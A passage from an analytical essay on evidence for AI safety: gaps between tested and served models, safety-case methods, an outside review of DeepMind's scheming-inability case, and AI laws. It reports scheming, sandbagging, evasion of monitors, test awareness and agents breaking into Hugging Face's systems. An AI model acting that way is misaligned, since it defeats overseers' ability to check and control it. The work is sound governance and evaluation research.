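AISI's investigation in October 2026 also suggests that practice doesn't yet match the proposal. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had rewarded reasoning that justified finishing the task, but they lacked the information about training to confirm this and relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions. Seth and Sankarapu sensibly argue that if testers can't reproduce the internal evidence, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

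### The tested model and the served model

Test results can also fail to apply to the deployed system because customers may not be using the model the developer tested. They reach the model through hidden instructions, filters, routing software and hardware settings, and a provider can change any of these without changing the model's name.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reviews the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 documented a full chain of custody, which would identify the exact version tested, let users see which version is answering them, and explain which changes trigger new tests or narrow earlier claims.

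The paper also reports four limited probes of deployed systems. One examined replies that steer the user towards safety without refusing, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Another compared DeepSeek V3 across endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model. A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the fourth repeated the same deterministic checks over 30 days. Behaviour could vary with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. No provider publicly links its service to a tested version, so an outsider can't tell what caused the variation or whether the published tests still apply.

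*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested. Even then, some of the dangerous-capability figures in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to look for danger, but those figures don't describe the model on sale. None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the safety report.

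A model's name does not reliably identify its version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. Customers may also find it hard to check for changes themselves, since six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Verification is technically possible, however. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, so a tester can later confirm that the served files are identical to the tested ones.

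A missing chain of custody doesn't prove that a provider switched anything. In Abraham and Bucknall's study, one person also did the initial scoring, although a co-author then audited the evidence. *IBIB* (2026), which proposes testing the service that a business buys rather than the model's name, acknowledges a similar limit on its evidence. A service can set its own limits on reply length or the number of images, and a benchmark that doesn't account for them can't distinguish a model's failure from the service's refusal, but the paper found no documented case of this mistake in a published benchmark.

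The gap between the tested system and the deployed one will widen if suppliers start to sell models that keep learning from their users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that such a model has no fixed version for test results to apply to.

### Claims that tests support well

Safety tests provide their strongest evidence when they find a dangerous capability. If a model completes a dangerous task once under fair conditions, it can do that task, whether or not it detected the test. A developer can then add safeguards or withhold the model without first determining its goals.

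Tests can also support a claim that a behavior is absent, if the limits of the claim are clear. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models for research sabotage, with no confirmed case. This result supports a claim about those models in those scenarios, but it is much weaker evidence that they would never sabotage anything.

The retailer's claims are modest, so tests can help a great deal. It could run 600 simulated conversations through the complete agent, with its real instructions and copies of its tools. If staff found no invented return policies, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.5% for similar conversations. An invented policy is usually a mistake that the model is unlikely to hide during tests, so test awareness matters less here than it does for a hidden objective. The retailer can still check whether the agent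 behaves differently in tests by comparing the test rate with the rate in a random sample of real conversations.

The retailer would also need to notice when the agent changes. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers attach a small set of fixed checks to results that depend on a hosted model, such as whether the model still calls tools correctly and refuses what it should. The retailer could run a similar set every night and repeat the 600 conversations when the results shift. For risks that no test can rule out, it can rely on limits outside the model, such as a payment system that rejects any refund above £150 whatever the model's objectives are.

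## Does a safety case stop records from standing in for safety?

A safety case would have required the retailer's head of operations to write down the premise that the refund rule separates rightful refunds from wrongful ones. Anyone on the fraud team could have quickly rejected that premise if they had seen it, but the covering note left it out.

The main argument for safety cases is that when authors write out every step between the evidence and the claim, a reader can point to the step that is missing or false. But authors can also fill a gap with a step that only sounds good, and a British inquiry in 2009 described what can happen when nobody checks the steps.

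### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

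The aircraft had a safety case that took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted by the London Review of Books in *Normalisation of deviance*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the manufacturers who wrote the case for the Ministry of Defence left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one. They didn't address the missing fire suppression, although fuel ran close to pipes at 400 degrees. He also said that the people responsible signed the case off during a PowerPoint session, and that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped to write it and very few people there knew it existed.

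A case with that many open risks should have been easy to challenge, but the engineers who knew about the aircraft's history of fuel leaks weren't among its readers. Everyone else took the document's existence, thickness and conclusion of "safe" as evidence of safety, much as people had with the retailer's file.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants padded them to justify invoices. Authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and assessed old aircraft as if they were still in the condition their designers intended. Auditors examined how a case had been produced and neglected its content. A former railway inspector had made a similar complaint to an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened on the ground.

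Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. The Review recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. It also recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would set out to manage risk instead of assuming safety. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the Review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. That supports the method, but it also means the method's value depended on the authors' care, which is hard to judge from the finished document.

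At the retailer, the staff who answer complaints about empty boxes have the equivalent of the ground crew's knowledge. A consultant working from the refund rule and the logs might never speak to these staff.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that preparing a safety case carefully is not enough. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that making such an argument invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for a conclusion one already holds. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will find evidence that it is, because even a dangerous system does most things correctly. In a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson added that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and that most of the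 published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

The message also raises practical problems. If applicants can choose any form of argument, regulators must be able to judge every form. One European regulator told Leveson that systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they relied on the applicants' probability calculations. He had no answer when Leveson asked how they could tell whether those calculations were right. Regulators also need enough staff. Norway had about 100 specialists to oversee 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson expected that American regulators with so few staff would not provide adequate oversight.

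Leveson prefers detailed rules based on past accidents, and points out that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, uses them. In the same exchange, Tracy White, who worked with safety cases in a regulated industry, said the weakness of such rules is that people used to them tend to argue that a system is safe because they did x, y and z, without explaining why x, y and z were enough for their project. The retailer made the same mistake in its covering note.

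Accident statistics don't settle the dispute. Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. The consultant Peter Wilkinson disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Drilling for oil is dangerous under any form of regulation, and Leveson accepts that it is "dicey" to link countries' accident rates to the way they regulate. The comparison with aviation has the same problem.

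The two sides disagree less about bias than they appear to. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject some common criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only ever write a case at the end of development. But they consider confirmation bias a credible objection, and they ask whether anyone has shown that safety cases work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also accepts that a good case has to examine why a system may be unsafe. The two sides still disagree about whether engineers can correct the bias from within the method.

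### Defeaters, counter-cases and the weight of evidence

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) try to stop records from standing in for safety by making the search for doubts part of building the safety case. They call a specific reason to doubt a step in the case a defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't justify the claim, for example because the retailer's scanner never checks what the agent promises customers. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as payment disputes showing that 2% of refunds went to fraudsters.

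Authors have to search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and record what they find. They can then show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or knowingly accept the remaining doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case good enough when no remaining credible doubt would change its conclusion.

They also want each step to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. Suppose the retailer argues that its agent is safe because it blocks refunds that are too large, too late or duplicated. The conclusion follows only with a further claim, that refunds can't go wrong in any other way. Someone who has to write that claim down and find evidence for it is much more likely to think of the empty-box fraud.

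A counter-case goes further because it is a complete assurance case for the opposite conclusion, here that the agent is unsafe. Its author will be biased in the other direction and will look hard for evidence that the first author had no reason to seek.

The last remedy is to weigh evidence by asking how well it separates a claim from its opposite. Let c be the claim, ¬c its opposite and e the evidence. P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

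weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

The weight runs from −1 to 1. Positive values favour the claim, and evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a weight of 0. The retailer's million "allow" decisions would have appeared whether or not wrongful refunds were rare, so their probability is 1 in both cases and their weight is 0. Suppose instead that staff check 600 refunds at random and find none wrongful. This would happen about 55% of the time if one refund in 1,000 were wrongful, but only about 0.24% of the time if one in 100 were. If the first rate represents the claim and the second its opposite, the weight is 0.99.

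Few claims about AI come with numbers like these, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, points out that they don't specify how much weight is enough. That safety case relied partly on monitoring for incidents, and there was serious doubt about whether monitoring would reveal them in time. Following the method, the paper weighed only the evidence that monitoring could detect incidents at all. It set aside the doubt about timing as a remaining risk, which somebody still has to decide whether to accept.

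A list of defeaters can also become another record that stands in for safety. An author in a hurry can list five doubts that are easy to answer, and the list will look thorough, so much depends on who looks for the defeaters.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In April 2026, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reported what happened when outsiders used Assurance 2.0 on a real AI safety case. Google DeepMind had published the case in 2025. It argued that one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument had two parts:

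1. To cause severe harm while working inside the company, a misaligned model would need two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and the other is basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows enough about its own circumstances to act on them.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient stealth or sufficient situational awareness.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months altogether. To counter the authors' bias, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Robin Bloomfield, who helped invent Assurance 2.0, co-authored the review, so it isn't an independent trial of the method.

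The reviewers praised DeepMind for choosing a claim about what the model could not do, which avoids the harder task of proving that its goals are good. They also praised the clear argument, the thoughtful tests, and DeepMind's decision to release those tests for others to use. They found DeepMind unusually open about possible defeaters, and it had already noted about half of those the reviewers list.

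The first problems were in the wording. DeepMind's summary described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, but its diagram of the argument used the stronger "could not" and left out the restriction to scheming. The case covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. It also didn't define "severe harm". The reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment or whether it was only research.

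The reviewers then criticised the first part of the argument, which assumes that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, people with access to a powerful system caused severe harm without stealth because the ordinary checks on their work failed.

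How much these examples prove depends on the meaning of "severe harm", which DeepMind left undefined. The reviewers' definition starts at losses above $1 billion or 100 deaths in one incident, so Knight Capital's loss is too small to count. Elsewhere DeepMind has described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and even the CrowdStrike outage might fall short of that. Still, if a bad change can get past the checks by accident, a model that makes one on purpose may not need to hide it very well.

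The reviewers also doubted that a model would be safe if it lacked only one of the two abilities. A model with poor situational awareness might find what it needs in its prompt, and a model with poor stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. They advised DeepMind to argue that a model lacks both abilities.

For the second part, the reviewers weighed DeepMind's test results as Assurance 2.0 recommends. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth or situationally aware behaviour on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only weak support for the claims that matter, namely that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness that would be relevant in deployment.

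Only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim useful support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to evade an active monitor. Two others were weak evidence against the claim, and in one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The 11 tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct tests, because nine of them checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. A model could also fail these tests because it was clumsy with its tools. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they would miss any awareness that builds up through memory.

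Finally, the reviewers built three counter-cases. These don't argue that severe harm will occur, only that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion.

- **The tests can't carry the claim.** DeepMind didn't rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It also relied almost entirely on behavioural tests, which can't establish the very low failure rates that critical systems need.
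- **Human oversight may be weaker than assumed.** The case didn't specify who reviews the model's work or how quickly they can stop it. A model can produce more than people can check, and the same flaw can appear in every copy at once.
- **Testing the product isn't enough.** DeepMind offered no assurance about how it controls changes to the model, protects the tests from tampering by the model, or resists commercial pressure to cut oversight.

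Nobody can meet the first counter-case's standard with behavioural tests alone, for the reasons Seth and Sankarapu give about hidden objectives. The reviewers would probably agree, since they want developers to add other kinds of evidence. They describe the gaps as typical of the field rather than specific to DeepMind. But a standard that every current safety case fails does little to help a developer decide which of two models is safer.

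The reviewers acknowledge most of their review's limits. They judged the case as if it supported a decision to deploy, though it may not have. They gave no numerical weights because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". Some of the team had never worked on safety cases before.

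DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft. According to Barrett and colleagues, its published position is that the defeaters it identified are important but the case will hold in the near future. The reviewers answer that DeepMind neither estimated those remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Both could be right, because a model may well be harmless even if nobody has made a sound case that it is.

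### Do AI developers write safety cases too late?

Barrett and colleagues' third counter-case resembles a broader criticism by Feakins and colleagues, who argue that research on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, has borrowed the name from safety engineering but left out much of the practice. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and keep the case up to date until they retire the system. Writers on frontier AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers haven't found it doing anything bad. The case for certifying an aircraft rests on decisions engineers made throughout its design as well as on test flights without a crash.

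People who start writing a safety case after the product is finished can do little except justify it. Feakins and colleagues call the likely result "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. They propose that developers identify hazards before training, log each one, record what they did to remove or reduce it, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. Their example addresses two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, the argument covers development, release and the period after release.

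This would give a reviewer much more to examine. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because aerospace engineers know which design decisions keep a wing attached, while nobody can yet name the training decisions that reliably prevent deception. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that used extra training to cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could record this as a step that reduced a hazard, but the evidence that it worked still comes from tests, and the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

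Feakins and colleagues respond to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This fairly describes good practice, but Greenblatt's worry is close to Leveson's, and the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were also supposed to be following good practice.

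### Will developers produce strong cases in time?

Some AI safety researchers are more pessimistic. They expect that companies probably won't produce high-assurance safety cases, which would show that the risk of catastrophe is very low, before they build systems that could cause one. One reason is that such a case would have to show that even the most capable governments couldn't steal the model. Another is that the numerical standard for scheming would be hard to meet.

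By the same formula as for hidden objectives, passing a company's tests lowers the estimated probability that a model is scheming from 5% to 0.1% only if the tests catch at least about 98% of scheming models. The company would have to show that they do, including for schemers unlike any that researchers have built on purpose. Weaker tests are enough if the starting estimate is lower, so two experts with different starting estimates can read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions.

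The sceptics also doubt that a company would stop if it couldn't make a safety case, because a pause might last years and let competitors take the lead. Some sceptics wouldn't want the more careful companies to pause alone, since that could leave less careful companies with the most powerful systems.

Defenders of safety cases concede part of this criticism. Buhl and colleagues think that developers can already write rudimentary cases, but that cases for future systems will probably require research breakthroughs. Other defenders reply that strong cases are possible for narrower risks, such as criminals misusing a model, because skilled testers can attack the safeguards for thousands of hours and count how often they succeed. A company could also aim for a less demanding risk limit. Even an unfinished case may improve researchers' thinking by making them consider failures too rare to show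 up in tests.

If companies will release models whether or not their safety case succeeds, a report that honestly estimates the risk may be more useful than a safety case they can't complete. The estimate can be high, and readers can act on it.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered Haddon-Cave's proposed name, "risk case", and rejected it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, but Anthropic now publishes documents called risk reports, a name closer to the one Haddon-Cave proposed.

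Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks a lot like a safety case. It sets out its argument about misaligned models as a series of numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It grades many of these claims in words, from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely", and lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is the kind of completeness claim that Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to write down. Although much of the argument depends on it, it takes up only about two pages of a section more than 60 pages long.

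METR, which helped investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and its verdicts have varied. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places.

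METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism of the argument doesn't imply that the risk was high. The review is the best evidence here that writing out an argument helps, because METR could compare the stated conclusion with the reasons given for it. METR (2026) published two versions of the review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

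In November, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the August report and agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to alert people before the risk becomes high, so missing a crossing would be serious even while the risk is still low.

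The terms of these reviews affect how much a reader can rely on them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the publication process.

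Reviewers have since gained more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR used extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

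The retailer's board had plenty of evidence but no argument, whereas public readers of METR's assessment can see its conclusions and some of its reasoning but little of the evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is sensible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that informed people could interpret differently.

Who asks for the review also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, had the power to request an external review of the August report and hadn't used it. METR has also tried writing the risk report itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of rogue deployments, meaning AI agents that run without their developer's permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outside author has less reason to look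 for evidence that a system is safe, although METR still depended on the four companies' cooperation.

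## What do AI laws accept as evidence of safety?

METR could publish its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports only on terms Anthropic had accepted. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some AI firms to produce similar reports, and a few of those laws require an outsider to check them.

A law can require a record, such as a log or a published report; a process, such as assessing risks and acting on the results; or an outcome, such as keeping wrongful decisions below a stated rate. The main AI laws mostly require records and processes, so a firm can usually prove that it complied without proving that its system is safe.

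| Law | What the firm must produce | Who checks | What the duty mainly concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk-management system, technical documentation, logs | Usually the provider itself, with national authorities able to step in | Process and records | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Process | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
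| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports | The state's Attorney General | Records, and keeping to the framework | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | A state office and the Attorney General | Records, and keeping to the framework | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit report | An independent auditor and the Attorney General | Records, and keeping to the framework | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
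| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit of a hiring tool, with a public summary | An independent auditor and a city department | Records | 5 July 2023 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act sets its strictest evidence requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists safety laws that already apply to products such as medical devices and lifts. Software that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III, but the retailer's refund agent probably falls under neither annex.

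None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk-management process throughout the system's life. It comes closest to requiring a safe outcome, because the provider (the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must judge the remaining risk acceptable and test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". But the Act doesn't specify what those thresholds should be. Two makers of hiring software could set maximum error rates of 1% and 10% and both follow the process, although a regulator could object that the higher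 limit was unsuitable for the software's purpose. Setting the threshold before the test at least prevents a provider from choosing one to fit its results.

Article 12 requires automatic logging that helps people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and follow its operation. It lists minimum contents for the logs of only one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A log that meets this minimum could help expose false matches, but it couldn't show how often the system failed to recognise somebody in the database, because the provider doesn't have to log inputs that produced no match.

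Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Zhao and colleagues note, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) observes that the Act doesn't properly specify how much understanding is enough. A provider could document a stop button, a training course and an on-screen warning without finding out whether any overseer would reject a bad recommendation. Anthropic tested this with planted commands, and most people failed the test.

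Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test for AI developers. An independent auditor would ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. An employer could similarly question the people who oversee its hiring software, and their answers would be better evidence of oversight than a certificate of attendance.

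### Who checks a high-risk system?

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, Article 43 requires the provider to do the assessment itself, without an outside body. Under Annex VI, the provider verifies its quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented.

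Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the official standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. Annex I products follow the procedures in their own safety laws, some of which also involve a notified body.

Under self-assessment, the provider both compiles the file and judges it, as the retailer's head of operations did. But the provider has more to lose, because it signs a legal declaration and authorities can demand the documentation and impose fines. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough outside assessors.

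Some systems will need no conformity assessment. According to the European Union's amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the duties start can keep selling the same design without certification until it significantly changes it. In 2028, an employer might therefore choose between two legal hiring tools, one with a full conformity file and one without. The missing file might mean only that the tool went on sale earlier.

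### What does presumption of conformity mean?

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. (An international certificate, such as one for ISO 42001, doesn't carry this presumption by itself.)

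A harmonised standard could specify how makers of hiring software should test for errors across groups of applicants. A small firm that followed the procedure would know it had done what was expected, and wouldn't have to argue from first principles that its testing was adequate. Regulators in different countries would also be more likely to reach the same conclusion about that testing.

Following the standard could therefore settle whether the firm had met the Act's testing requirement. The software's fairness to applicants would still depend on whether the standard required a good test and whether the employer's applicants resembled the people in the test data. Kelly describes a rule as a safety argument made in advance, so a firm that follows the standard is relying on that argument, including any mistakes in it.

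Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, if a national authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must order the firm to deal with the risk. A provider can therefore have a valid conformity assessment and still have to withdraw its product.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Separate duties apply to general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model (including by attacking it as an adversary would), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

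These duties are already in force. The original text of *Article 113* applied them from 2 August 2025 but delayed the article on fines, which took effect a year later. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments didn't postpone them.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet the EU AI Act's safety requirements. The developer defines levels of risk and decides in advance which it will accept. It then tests the model and sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. This is close to a safety case, because the developer has to supply an argument as well as evidence, but the developer also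 sets the standard that the argument has to meet.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. The European Union's amending regulation states that codes like this one have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A developer can still rely on the Code to show how it meets its duties, but a harmonised standard would give the developer more legal protection.

The AI Office can check the developer's account. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Few other regulators can test a model directly. The results would have the limits of any behavioural test, but the developer would no longer choose the tests.

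### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as sharing one template. Their main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using over 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about serious incidents.

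California's SB 53, which set the pattern for later laws, requires a developer to write a framework describing the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous and what it would do if a model reached them. The law doesn't specify the thresholds. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use any. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework.

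New York nearly went further and imposed an outcome duty. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it set no numerical limit for that risk. After negotiations with the governor, legislators amended the Act to resemble SB 53 and dropped the ban. The Act now mostly requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours.

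Illinois kept the template, but it is the only one of the three states that also requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Washington Examiner headline *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* suggests that the auditor will judge whether the models are safe.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the developer's framework is good enough or whether any model is safe.

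*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which examine whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, would control the risk. Illinois requires a compliance review. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards once a model can complete nine out of ten tasks in a weapons test. An auditor can confirm that the model completed six and that the developer kept its promise, without asking whether a model that completes six is already dangerous.

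The same section of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section may have to examine whether the developer's public claims are true. But the prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an auditor could read the prohibition narrowly. Nobody will know how auditors treat it until after the first audits in 2028.

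The Act gives the auditor some independence. Neither party can have a financial interest in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor gets access to unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditors by who controls them, and gives an outside firm paid by the company it audits the third of four grades. The top grade goes to an auditor appointed and paid by someone else. The paper also warns that a badly designed audit produces irrelevant findings, even if the auditor is very independent.

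All three laws let developers write frameworks that promise little. A developer can face a penalty for breaking a promise but not for omitting one, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. Publishing the frameworks discourages this vagueness, because customers and rivals can compare them. In Illinois, a developer that materially changes its framework must also publish its reasons within 30 days.

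Incident reports come closer to evidence about outcomes. But Illinois counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The other critical incidents it recognizes are deception of the developer and catastrophic harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without hurting anyone. Illinois would probably require a developer to report a similar break-in only if it involved deception that materially increased catastrophic risk.

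### New York City's hiring law

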